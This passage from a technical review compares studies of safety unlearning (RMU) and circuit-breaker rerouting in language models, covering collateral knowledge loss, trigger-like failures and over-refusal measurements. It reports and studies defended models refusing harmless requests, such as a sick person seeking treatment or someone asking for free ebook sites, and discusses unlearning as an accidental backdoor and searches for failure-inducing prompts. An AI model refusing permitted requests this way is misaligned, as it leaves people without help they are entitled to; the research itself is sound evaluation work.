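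Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to see whether the base model matters. The loss curves were nearly identical across models, and they conclude that the ripple effect is probably a property of the unlearning method. The evidence for this is good for ELM, which they ran on all four models, but the RMU comparison covers only Llama-3 and Zephyr, and they did not repeat RR at all. Li and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the conclusion for RMU, since Mixtral kept much more of its virology knowledge than Yi did, though the two models had different training settings.

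The most surprising result is that accuracy after unlearning was far lower on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about neighboring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb next door" and suggest that current methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the underlying concepts largely intact. If they are right, unlearning interferes less with a biology student's harmless questions than the WMDP scores imply, but it also does less to stop an attacker.

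### How far to trust the distance scale

Rinberg and colleagues checked their pipeline with 61 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who gave more than 5,200 responses. The workers saw material drawn from the biology questions and material built the same way from 100 school topics such as photosynthesis.

In one experiment, workers judged which of two articles was closer to a seed topic. On the biology material, they agreed with the ranking in 62% of responses and disagreed in 15%. In the rest, they called it a tie or didn't know the topic. When one article came from the top ten and the other from far down the list, agreement was between 85% and 97%. When both were far from the seed, agreement fell to chance. The ranking can therefore separate articles close to the topic from distant ones, but small differences in rank mean little.

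In other experiments, workers checked the topics and the questions. They picked the right topic for 96% of the WMDP questions and 85% of the article excerpts. They answered "I don't know" to about a quarter of the generated questions when they didn't have the extracted facts, and almost never when they did. Their accuracy did not fall with distance from the target topic, which makes it less likely that badly written questions shaped the curves. But the workers weren't biologists, so Rinberg and colleagues first had a language model remove the harder biology questions. The check is therefore weakest for specialist questions, which matter most near a bioweapons topic.

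Overlap between the seeds is a bigger problem. The unlearning targets all of them at once, but each distance is measured from one seed at a time, so a question appears at nearly eight different distances on average. Suppose an article on vaccines is at rank 5 for smallpox and rank 400 for aflatoxin, a mold toxin. If the model loses 20 points on that article, the loss counts at both ranks. This makes the damage look more spread out than it is, understating losses close to the target and overstating them far away. Rinberg and colleagues considered counting each topic only at its smallest distance, which would avoid this, but chose the simpler average.

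The answer key is also uneven, with B or C correct in 81.7% of the questions and A in only 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the measured losses, because both models answer the same questions. That holds if a corrupted model picks letters evenly, since it would still score 25%. But a model that always picked C would score 44%, and one that always picked A would score 10%. Farrell and colleagues' corrupted model chose A 62% of the time. A model that did the same here and spread its other guesses evenly would score about 18%. Part of the difference between two methods' curves could therefore come from which letter each corrupted model picks most often.

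### Searching for questions that fail

Ko and colleagues tested free-text answers. They define a knowledge hole as a well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. The forget set must also not contain the information needed to answer it. For RMU, they used the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released.

They began with what they call adjacent knowledge, harmless questions built from terms in the forget set. They had a language model write five general-knowledge questions about terms in each of 200 passages from WMDP's biology forget set. They told it to prefer terms on the border between general biology and expert virology. The instructions included sample questions about what cytomegalovirus is and about the significance of a survey of farm workers.

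This gave 1,000 questions. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then discarded any question that was badly formed or that a passage in the forget set could help answer, leaving only 105. The forget set is made of research papers, which contain much harmless background, so the filter probably removed many harmless questions along with any hazardous ones. For example, it would discard a question about how a common disease spreads if one of the papers explained it. The discarded questions were closer to the forget set than those that remained, so results on the final 105 may well understate how often RMU fails on harmless questions in this area.

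GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete reply. The latent questions in this table come from a separate search:

| Zephyr-7B | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent questions (105): mean rating | 7.85 | 4.50 |
| Adjacent questions: share rated 1 | 0% | 45.7% |
| Latent questions (75): mean rating | 7.75 | 1.04 |
| Latent questions: share rated 1 | 0% | 98.7% |
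| MT-Bench (chat ability) | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The adjacent result is more informative for ordinary users. RMU seems to have ruined nearly half of the answers and left most of the others almost untouched. The mean of 4.50 combines 48 answers that scored 1 with 57 that averaged about 7.4, not much below the original model's 7.85. One would expect this pattern from a detector that either fires or doesn't. With only 105 questions, the true failure rate for questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

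Most of these failures would be obvious to a user, because the answers became less fluent as well as less accurate. On a separate five-point scale, the average fluency rating fell from 4.83 to 2.89, about as much as the accuracy rating (4.85 to 2.96). If the model had only forgotten facts, its answers would be wrong but still fluent.

### What the 98.7% figure means

To find holes beyond the adjacent questions, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second language model, Llama-2-7B, to rewrite starting questions into new ones. This model earned the highest reward when its question was valid and the unlearned model answered with gibberish, and it earned extra for variety. The starting questions came from both the biology forget set and ordinary Wikipedia text, so the search could reach topics far from virology. Ko and colleagues call what it found latent knowledge holes.

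Ko and colleagues then kept only the 1,627 questions that had earned the highest score during this training. The filter for validity and overlap with the forget set cut these to 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75. The unlearned model failed on 74 of the 75.

The 98.7% is unsurprising, because every question in that set was included for having already broken the model. It shows that the failures are repeatable, but it doesn't estimate how often users would meet them. That would require a sample of questions people actually ask, chosen without looking at the unlearned model's answers. The 45.7% on adjacent questions comes closer, since Ko and colleagues wrote those without feedback from the model, but they still chose them for being close to the forget set.

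The latent questions are better evidence of where the damage is. The unlearned model replied with disconnected fragments of words and punctuation when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. It also broke down on questions about the limitations of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance and how the cholera bacterium survives in the environment. A student or a public health worker could easily ask any of these questions.

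Ko and colleagues describe latent knowledge as covering broader, unrelated topics, but for RMU the search rarely found questions far from the target topic. When they grouped the 75 questions by theme, the themes were topics such as viral genetics, vaccine development, diagnostics and treatment. For three other unlearning methods, the same search turned up questions on cooking, mythology and how to catch a butterfly. Those methods ran on a different base model (Mistral-7B) with a different forget set, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the search was set up to favor varied failures, and for RMU it found them mostly in virology.

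LLMU, one of the other methods, can damage neighboring knowledge abruptly. Its forget set had 50 harmful samples, on subjects such as drugs and weapons. After 600 training steps, the model still gave harmful answers to two of them (4%), and its answers to adjacent questions averaged 7.0. After 740 steps, it gave no harmful answers, but the average had fallen to 3.4. Adding the discovered holes (questions the model no longer answered well) to the training data did not fix the problem, because either harmful answers came back or new holes opened.

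### Can both results be right?

Rinberg and colleagues call the damage localized because accuracy falls less on neighboring questions than on WMDP. Ko and colleagues call it severe because the unlearned model does much worse than the original. Both can be true. Suppose a model used to get 70% of multiple-choice questions right, and RMU turns its answers to 46% of the neighboring ones into guesses. Accuracy on those neighboring questions would fall by about 21 points. If the model also lost 84% of its above-chance accuracy on WMDP biology, as Zephyr did, its accuracy there would fall by about 38 points. The neighboring questions would look about half as damaged as the target, although nearly half of the answers to them would be guesses.

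Answer format probably adds to the difference. A multiple-choice test needs only one letter, while a free-text answer has to stay coherent for its whole length, and the model's own mention of a virus may trigger the defense partway through. Doshi and Stickland's finding that the unlearned Zephyr often gave no usable answer is consistent with this. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Zephyr fell to the level of guessing on MMLU's virology test, which is also multiple choice.

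That virology score suggests that unlearning affects more than the exact WMDP questions. Li and colleagues trained RMU on biology papers and kept the WMDP questions for testing, so RMU could not have learned to react to the wording of those questions. This counts against Rinberg and colleagues' suggestion that a model may have unlearned only the items it saw in training. The open-ended questions that made Ko and colleagues' model fail don't look like WMDP items either.

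The base model is also a poor explanation. Ko and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr, while Rinberg and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama-3, but Rinberg and colleagues found nearly the same RMU curves for both models. Differences between training runs are a better explanation, since Doshi and Stickland found unlearning to be erratic.

The choice of neighbors probably matters most. Ko and colleagues took their terms from the forget set, so their questions share its vocabulary. Rinberg and colleagues averaged over the neighbors of every WMDP topic, and those topics range from smallpox and nerve agents to polyvinylpyrrolidone, a common polymer. If RMU destroys the model's knowledge of virology but barely affects its knowledge of polymers, the average damage will look moderate, just as the loss in virology is hard to see in the overall MMLU score. Plotting the virology seeds separately would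 test this. Spurious neighbors such as the *Agent Orange* album dilute the average further. The gap between WMDP and its neighbors shrinks when Rinberg and colleagues plot it by cosine similarity instead of rank, so the choice of scale accounts for some of the gap.

Poorly chosen neighbor topics can't fully explain the gap, though, because the earlier draft of *RippleBench* found it even for questions about the seed topics. Those questions ask for facts from a Wikipedia article, whereas WMDP asks about specialist methods and mechanisms. A defense that blocks the specialist questions but spares the Wikipedia ones is doing roughly what Li and colleagues wanted when they separated general knowledge from expert knowledge. The gap may therefore partly reflect the selectivity that legitimate users need, even if it looks like shallow unlearning to someone worried about attackers.

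Zephyr's own results, arranged by subject, give a rough picture of how far RMU's damage reaches:

| Questions | Measure of damage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Above-chance accuracy lost | 84% |
| MMLU virology | Above-chance accuracy lost | 97% |
| Ko and colleagues' adjacent questions | Answers rated 1 out of 10 | 46% |
| MMLU college biology | Above-chance accuracy lost | 11% |

Scores were higher on the adjacent questions than on MMLU virology, possibly because the adjacent questions also cover cancer biology, genetics and food safety. By these figures, RMU leaves a model almost unable to answer questions about viruses, reduces its performance unevenly in nearby fields, and has little effect on most of general biology. The table mixes two answer formats, so the differences between its rows are only approximate. Testing one unlearned model on the same questions in both formats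 would show how much of the difference comes from the format, but neither group did that.

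## Why do harmless questions set the defense off?

RMU does most of its damage to harmless questions that resemble its forget set. One explanation is that training gives the model a crude trigger, because the forget texts mix harmless and hazardous material and the retain texts don't show where the hazard ends. Better training could fix that. Another explanation is that harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap. In that case better training could not fix the problem, because even a perfect trigger could not remove the hazardous knowledge without removing some harmless knowledge too.

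### Harmless text in the forget set

Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from biomedical papers on PubMed that were sources for the WMDP questions. A paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible also explains what the virus is, how many people it infects, how the researchers grew their cells and which statistical test they ran. RMU's forget loss averages over every token in the passage, so a sentence about keeping cells at 37 °C counts as much as a sentence about a dangerous mutation.

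When Dang and colleagues reran RMU for their study of random perturbations, they limited each biology paper to 500 tokens, roughly a page. If they kept the start of each paper, the model learned to disrupt mostly abstracts and introductions.

The cybersecurity passages came from a search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using about twenty terms. Some of the terms, such as "data exfiltration", describe attacks, but others describe everyday work. Software testers find bugs in their own products by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes. Administrators use network sniffing to diagnose faults. The language-model filter for attack-related detail must have removed a lot of innocent text. The remaining passages presumably still contain ordinary code and comments, and the loss applies to those too.

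The model doesn't necessarily learn to react to every word in these texts. A token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so the model can treat "cells" one way in a smallpox paper and another way in an article on yeast. The retain loss also protects common words, because they appear often in Wikipedia, but it does little to protect words that are frequent in virology papers and rare in the retain set. "Capsid", the name for a virus's protein shell, is probably one of these words, and introductory virology questions use many of them.

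### A retain set with nothing near the boundary

RMU's retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Dang and colleagues followed the original recipe and report using only the test portion of WikiText's smaller edition, which can include only a few virology articles, if any.

Suppose every text had a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles research on dangerous viruses. The Wikipedia articles might all score below 20 and the forget papers above 80. A trigger that fires above 30 would then do as well in training as one that fires above 75, because no training text scores between 20 and 80. An introductory virology question at 60 would set off only the first trigger. Which trigger the model learns would depend on incidental things such as its starting weights and the training settings. This may partly explain why Mixtral kept some of its above-chance accuracy in virology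 while Yi kept none.

Li and colleagues partly blamed this retain set for the loss in virology. They had also built two retain sets closer to the forget texts, one from general biology papers and one from GitHub passages found with terms such as "operating systems" and "web development". They left both out because RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts. With similar texts, the model risked relearning what RMU was removing. Their choice made the unlearning stronger but left the boundary undefined.

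### Rerouting also trains on the user's words

RR's forget set contains only machine-written harmful requests and replies, not research papers. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's words as well as the assistant's to make the defense more robust.

Including the request in the loss fits awkwardly with their argument that RR blocks harmful outputs and doesn't need to recognize harmful inputs. The model can then reduce the loss by reacting to the request alone, before any harmful answer exists. A novelist's question about a poisoning could set off the same reaction because it shares many words with a poisoner's. The effect is probably weaker on Llama-3, where they removed harmful requests from the training exchanges and kept the replies. Their experiments vary the training texts and the loss function but don't isolate this choice, so we don't know how many of the false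 alarms it causes.

RR's retain set covers the boundary better than RMU's. It includes ordinary chat, XSTest (a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusals) and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals. Without the refusal examples, the model resisted more attacks but lost some general ability, which suggests that the retain texts help set the boundary.

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues split the harmful texts into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category, and its resistance in the other categories depended on how similar they were to its own. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, protected against more of the other categories than training on cybercrime did. The experiment tested only harmful requests, but if a trigger trained on one kind of harm also fires on similar kinds, it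 probably also fires on some harmless questions about similar topics.

### One virus name in an unrelated question

If a crude trigger causes the false alarms, a term from the forget set should disrupt questions on any subject. Dang and colleagues tested this by replacing one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the COVID-19 virus and a frequent term in the forget set. One example is a question about what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve. The right answer, paralysis of the facial muscles, is still among the options.

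This should make the questions slightly easier, since the virus is an implausible answer to most of them. The original Zephyr did improve a little, but every unlearned model got worse:

| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MMLU with the virus name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| NPO (worse of two versions) | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| DPO (worse of two versions) | 53.5 | 24.9 |

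RSV (Random Steering Vector) is a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to each original activation. The last two methods, NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), train on the model's outputs. DPO teaches the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" over the text it is meant to forget.

Assuming the model guesses at random whenever RMU fires, RMU fired on about 36% of the MMLU questions with the virus name and about 5% of the same questions without it. Most of MMLU has nothing to do with coronaviruses, so shared knowledge can't explain the difference. RMU is also not a simple keyword filter, which would have fired on every question that contained the name.

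Dang and colleagues also tested two-word phrases from the forget texts, ranking them by how similar each was in meaning to the document it came from. The most similar phrases did the most damage. So the model reacts more strongly to some tokens than to others, even though the forget loss weights them all equally.

RMU's accuracy fell as the on-topic phrase got longer, from 52.7% with 2 words to 48.3% with 4, 44.6% with 8 and 41.8% with 16. Longer phrases might also lower an ordinary model's accuracy, so unlearning may not account for the whole trend. Still, the trend is consistent with a trigger that responds to how much on-topic material a question contains, and a real virology question contains a lot.

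### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

Dang and colleagues compare these failures to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, then gives the output the attacker chose. In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned examples, its terms to the trigger, the distant point $c\,\mathbf{u}$ to the attacker's chosen output, and the retain loss to training on clean examples. The comparison isn't exact, since nobody intends the trigger to fire on harmless questions and the model gains no malicious ability.

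To analyze the effect, they assume that a forget-set term shifts the activation $z$ of a harmless question by a small random vector $\epsilon$, with mean zero and variance $\eta$ in every direction. The change in the model's output is then approximately

$$\Delta \approx J^\top \epsilon, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta\, J^\top J),$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in $z$. A larger $\eta$ means larger random errors. They reasoned that a larger $c$, which moves hazardous activations further, should therefore make the model more fragile. Accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as they raised $c$. Since deeper layers need a larger $c$, they recommend applying RMU at an early layer.

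The assumption is doubtful for RMU, which pushes hazardous tokens a long way toward a single point. Dang and colleagues checked it by plotting the shifts at layer 7 along their two main directions. The shifts looked roughly normal and centered near zero, but the plot doesn't cover the thousands of other directions. The finding about $c$ doesn't depend on the theory, though, because they measured it directly.

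### Training with noise

Dang and colleagues' remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes the retain loss by adding a small random vector with variance $\nu$ to the frozen model's activations at one layer, so the target that the trained model has to match varies slightly each time. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to the kind of disturbance that a stray term causes. It adds negligible computation.

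On Zephyr, this raised RMU's accuracy on the questions with the virus name from 47.3% to 52.3%. Adaptive RMU's accuracy rose from 43.3% to 56.6%, about the same as its ordinary MMLU score. The drawback was that WMDP accuracy also rose by about 1.5 points in both cases. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, helped RMU less and made Adaptive RMU worse.

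They also tested RMU on two other models, this time with unaltered questions from two neighboring subjects:

| RMU, without noise → with noise | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 31.4 → 34.6 | 31.7 → 31.7 |
| All MMLU | 60.3 → 60.2 | 58.2 → 58.6 |
| MMLU with the virus name | 34.4 → 47.3 | 27.2 → 42.2 |
| College biology | 34.7 → 60.4 | 25.0 → 38.1 |
| Computer security | 29 → 33 | 33 → 46 |

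The results for college biology are the most relevant to real users, who don't put virus names into unrelated questions. Llama-3 gained almost 26 points there, while its WMDP accuracy rose by only 3. The changes in computer security are less certain, because that test has only 100 questions.

Noise did not help RMU in a test closer to natural text, in which Dang and colleagues replaced the virus name with phrases from the forget set. RMU's accuracy was 52.1% with noise and 52.7% without for two-word phrases, and 41.4% and 41.8% for 16-word phrases. Noise did raise Adaptive RMU's accuracy, by 5.4 points with two-word phrases. The best amount of noise differs between methods, so developers have to search for it, and too much lowers accuracy again. Noise also does not fix a model whose original unlearning was far too strong or too weak. In some tests, it made the suppressed knowledge easier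 to restore.

The theory behind the remedy is weak. Dang and colleagues derive the probability that a forget-set term no longer increases the model's error:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+r}\right)$$

Here $r$ compares how sensitive the error is to small changes in the activations with the term present and without it. If $\eta$ equals $\nu$ and $r$ is 1, the probability is 35%, and four times as much noise raises it to 42%. (The variances in the paper's proof imply $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ in place of $1+r$, which would lower the 35% to 30%.) The probability can never exceed 50%. Even with a great deal of noise, the error is only as likely to fall as to rise, so the result does not guarantee robustness.

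RMU's retain loss is a squared distance, so adding noise with mean zero to the target increases the average loss by the same amount whatever the model's weights are. The noise therefore can't change which weights minimize the average loss. Any benefit must come from the randomness it adds to individual training steps, which may be why the gains for RMU are so uneven.

### Could the knowledge itself overlap?

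Li and colleagues warned that unlearning inherently reduces a model's abilities, because much scientific knowledge is dual-use. They deliberately wrote some WMDP questions about components of hazardous knowledge. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, so a model that knows less about these components is less help in building one. But malware analysts need to understand the same components. If the model relies on the same facts, stored in the same weights, to answer both the analyst and the attacker, removing those facts leaves it unable to help either.

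The two explanations make different predictions:

| | If the trigger is crude | If knowledge overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| A forget-set term in an unrelated question | Accuracy falls | Little or no effect |
| Failed answers | Often gibberish | Wrong or vague, but fluent |
| Training that restores harmless knowledge | Hazardous knowledge stays suppressed | Hazardous knowledge returns too |
| RMU activations on failed questions | Abnormally long | Possibly normal |

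The virus-name experiment clearly supports the idea that the trigger is crude. So does Ko and colleagues' finding that RMU reduced fluency about as much as accuracy on harmless questions near the forget set.

The evidence on restoring knowledge is mixed. Noise restored 13 points to Mistral's scores in both college biology and computer security without changing its WMDP accuracy, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. However, Dang and colleagues didn't report virology, where the overlap with hazardous biology is presumably greatest. Li and colleagues said they rejected closer retain sets because they worried that preserving general biology would bring hazardous biology back, which also suggests that overlap is a cause. This isn't conclusive, since RMU changes only three layers and may separate similar texts poorly.

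Li and colleagues' physics experiment doesn't favor either explanation, because Zephyr had little mathematical knowledge to lose and the training texts contained little mathematics. Physics depends on mathematics, and when RMU removed physics from Zephyr, accuracy in mathematics fell by about 5 points. Li and colleagues describe this as a small variation, but Zephyr had started not far above chance, so it lost more than half of its above-chance accuracy. They had also stripped most of the equations out of the physics textbooks in the forget set.

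### Normal activations, collapsed scores

For RMU, activation length should be the most direct evidence of a trigger, because activations become abnormally long when it fires. But Li and colleagues' measurements on Yi-34B are hard to reconcile with the trigger explanation. Activation lengths stayed close to normal on their unused retain sets of general biology and computing, which they took as a sign that RMU preserves harmless knowledge. Yet the same model fell to chance in virology and lost most of its above-chance accuracy in computer security. If a trigger caused those losses, it is unclear why it didn't fire on the biology texts.

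The likely answer is that those texts contained very little virology. Li and colleagues sampled papers from across general biology, left out everything in the forget set, and used keywords to exclude the topics of the WMDP questions. Those topics include viral genetics and viral vectors, so the exclusion probably removed much of ordinary virology. The computing passages came from searches for subjects such as databases and web development, with no search term for security. Both sets resemble the college subjects in MMLU, where Yi's scores fell only slightly. The activation lengths and the test scores therefore both suggest that RMU leaves general biology largely intact, but the lengths provide no evidence about virology.

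Averages could also hide some firings. If the activations on one token in a hundred became ten times as long, the average length would rise by only 9%. That would be hard to see on a plot scaled to fit the much longer activations on the forget set.

A better test would measure activation lengths on MMLU's virology questions before and after RMU. If the activations were abnormally long on the questions the model now gets wrong, the trigger would be at least part of the cause, and training texts closer to the boundary might prevent some of the loss. If they were normal, the model would probably have lost the knowledge itself. The RMU version of Zephyr is public, so researchers could run this test without training a new model.

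## How often does rerouting fire in ordinary conversation?

RR's forget set covers many kinds of harm, so harmless questions close to those topics can come up in any chat that mentions a crime, a weapon or the law. In 2024, two groups measured how often RR causes refusals of harmless requests, and their results differed widely. Zou and colleagues found that it raised Llama-3's refusals of real user requests by 4 percentage points. The research group Confirm Labs found a rise of more than 34 points on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

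### Five hundred real requests

Zou and colleagues used WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They picked 500 English requests labeled non-toxic and measured how often each model refused. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Refusals out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B with RR | 17 | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 53 | 10.6% |
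| Llama-3-8B | 11 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 31 | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 103 | 20.6% |

The adversarially trained Mistral had learned to resist one type of automated attack by training on examples of it. It refused three times as many harmless requests as the RR version.

With only 11 refusals out of 500, Llama-3's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.9%. With 31, the RR version's could be from 4.4% to 8.7%. The ranges don't overlap, so RR almost certainly made Llama-3 refuse more, but the increase could plausibly be as small as 1.5 percentage points or as large as 6.5. On Mistral, the increase is only seven refusals, which could be chance.

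Zou and colleagues counted the original models' refusals by keyword alone and added the perplexity check for the RR models, since keywords miss gibberish. For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in five, the perplexity would be 5. A string of unrelated word fragments can score in the thousands.

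This check can be wrong in both directions. A useless reply that repeats one word or prints only blank lines can have low perplexity, because it soon becomes easy to predict. An unusual but good answer can have high perplexity, and it would then count against an RR model but not against the original, which had only the keyword check.

The choice of requests also affects the refusal rate. A toxicity filter probably removes some harmless requests that contain alarming words, the kind most likely to trigger RR. It also misses some harmful requests, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about a newer version of WildChat, so not every refusal is a mistake. That report tested three current open-weight models on 100,000 WildChat prompts. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. The RR version of Llama-3 would be above all three, though not by a wide margin. The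 comparison is loose because the Beam test identified refusals with a language model rather than keywords.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Confirm Labs tested the RR version of Llama-3 within days of its release. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the group reported that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate prompts that trigger over-refusal automatically, since they are hard to write by hand. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts in ten categories that models commonly refuse. About 1,000 of them form a separate hard set, which even leading models struggled with. Cui and colleagues added 600 toxic prompts as a control, so that a model can't do well on the benchmark overall by answering everything.

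Confirm Labs' 38.5% is more striking because it came from the general set, not the hard one. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plotted the activations of two ordinary models on both sets. Prompts from the general set, which models rarely refuse, lay close to plainly benign prompts, while the hard ones lay closer to harmful prompts. In *FalseReject* (2025), eight ordinary models refused an average of 6.2% of OR-Bench prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, at 23.1%, and a slightly later 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 3.5%.

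After readers asked about the gap between the two tests, one of the post's authors ran five models on both. For WildChat, the author used a fresh random sample of 200 requests:

| Refusal rate | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The WildChat results broadly agree with those of Zou and colleagues. Opus refuses far more than the RR model on WildChat, but the RR model refuses more than Opus on OR-Bench, where it is the clear outlier.

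### What the two tests measure

The author then read every WildChat request that at least one of the five models had refused. Most of the refusals had little to do with harm. The Claude models declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, for example, while GPT-4o wrote it. Some answers labeled as refusals were requests for clarification, and others were mislabeled by GPT-4o, which scored the answers. Zou and colleagues had pointed out that their RR models refused much less often than Claude 3 Opus. If many of Opus's refusals come from a policy on copyright, that comparison is little help in estimating how often RR mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

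Comparing Llama-3 with its RR version is more informative, because both models started with the same policies. The author judged the extra refusals on WildChat to be similar to those on OR-Bench. When a user asked for two websites with free ebooks, Llama-3 suggested Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, but the RR model refused.

The two tests may be measuring the same fault in different mixes of prompts. If RR caused extra refusals only on prompts like OR-Bench's, where it raised the refusal rate by 34.5 points, about 12% of WildChat requests would have to be of that kind to produce the 4-point increase there. That share seems high for requests that have passed a toxicity filter, so RR probably also fires on some requests that sound innocent.

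One commenter suggested that developers might care more about data like WildChat because it is closer to what people type. The author preferred OR-Bench for research on defenses because it concentrates on requests that a defense is likely to get wrong. Both choices are reasonable. WildChat gives a better estimate of how often a typical user would encounter a false alarm. OR-Bench gives a better idea of what happens to people whose everyday work involves alarming words, such as crime novelists or nurses on a poisons hotline, although its machine-written prompts may not resemble what those people type.

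Other defenses show the same gap. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), the defenses Self-Reminder and RPO led a model to refuse fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding problems on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found over-refusal consistently worse across many defenses on XSTest than on everyday requests from Open Assistant, a collection of chat conversations. A low refusal rate on everyday requests is therefore weak evidence that a defense rarely refuses harmless questions near dangerous topics.

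XSTest is a poor test of RR. It was in Zou and colleagues' retain set, so a good score could come from training on those prompts. It has also become too easy for current models to show differences between them. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the newer FalseReject prompts.

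### Is it a fault to refuse a suspicious prompt?

Some OR-Bench prompts are very odd. One asks for help installing Python without unauthorized access or illicit activities. A reader of the post thought it was fine for a model to refuse this. Few people would ask for Python that way unless they were testing the model, so refusing would rarely affect ordinary users.

The author replied that where a developer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is a separate issue from how hard it is for an attacker to get a model across that line. The two are easy to confuse because a developer can make attacks harder by moving the line so that the model refuses more. Part of RR's robustness could come from refusing more in this way. The comparison with a classifier at a matched false-positive rate is relevant to this question, and the answer affects how much credit RR deserves as a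 defense.

The model's response to the Python example is also easier to defend than its responses to the same author's other prompts. In one, the author told the RR model that they had Covid and could barely breathe, and asked for help getting treatment "without breaking the law". It refused. The phrase is unusual, but a frightened person without insurance or immigration papers might well write something like it, and a refusal could do real harm. The model also refused to respond helpfully to a remark that a neighbor was a drug dealer who liked big guns and explosives, even though the remark didn't ask for anything. The original Llama-3 expressed sympathy.

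The author concluded from examples like these that RR had made the model react more to particular words, such as "illegal", and less to the meaning of the whole request. Another commenter objected that this couldn't fully explain the model's behavior. The RR model correctly refused a question about how to put one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no alarming word, and it refused harmful requests translated into French. The commenter allowed that these might be easy cases. Llama-3 may also have refused them before RR, in which case the refusals are weak evidence of RR's effect.

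Even if RR recognizes harmful meaning, a single phrase could still trigger it. The French examples show that the model can refuse without the usual English words, but not that it answers normally when those words appear in a harmless request. Dang and colleagues' virus-name experiment found a similar effect in RMU, where one term caused many extra failures but the model still answered most questions that contained it. Plausibly, alarming words bring a request closer to the point where RR fires, and the rest of the request determines whether it gets there.

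### Later tests on harmless prompts

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, trained their own RR models and ran them on four sets of harmless prompts. People wrote the XSTest and OKTest prompts by hand, while OR-Bench and PHTest are machine-generated. Each cell below gives the refusal rate of the original model, then the rate after RR on single-turn harmful exchanges like those Zou and colleagues used, and then the rate after Lu and colleagues added harmful material from multi-turn conversations:

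| Refusals (%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 8.0 → 14.3 → 36.0 | 1.7 → 6.7 → 34.0 | 4.3 → 18.0 → 55.0 |
| PHTest | 13.7 → 26.0 → 52.0 | 5.6 → 14.7 → 43.7 | 13.0 → 23.0 → 50.0 |
| XSTest | 6.8 → 12.0 → 23.6 | 6.0 → 9.2 → 20.4 | 10.0 → 28.8 → 45.2 |
| OKTest | 9.0 → 16.0 → 27.7 | 19.3 → 19.0 → 26.0 | 21.0 → 28.0 → 32.3 |

The middle figures are the closest to Zou and colleagues' recipe. They show Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench rising by about 6 percentage points, compared with 34 in Confirm Labs' test. The percentages fit a sample of about 300 prompts, which is too large for chance to explain such a difference. Training may explain some of it, since Lu and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at more layers and put adapters throughout the model, whereas Confirm Labs tested the version that Zou and colleagues had released. Scoring may also contribute,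 since the two groups got different refusal rates (8% and 4%) even for the original Llama-3. That gap would widen after RR if only one group counted gibberish as a refusal.

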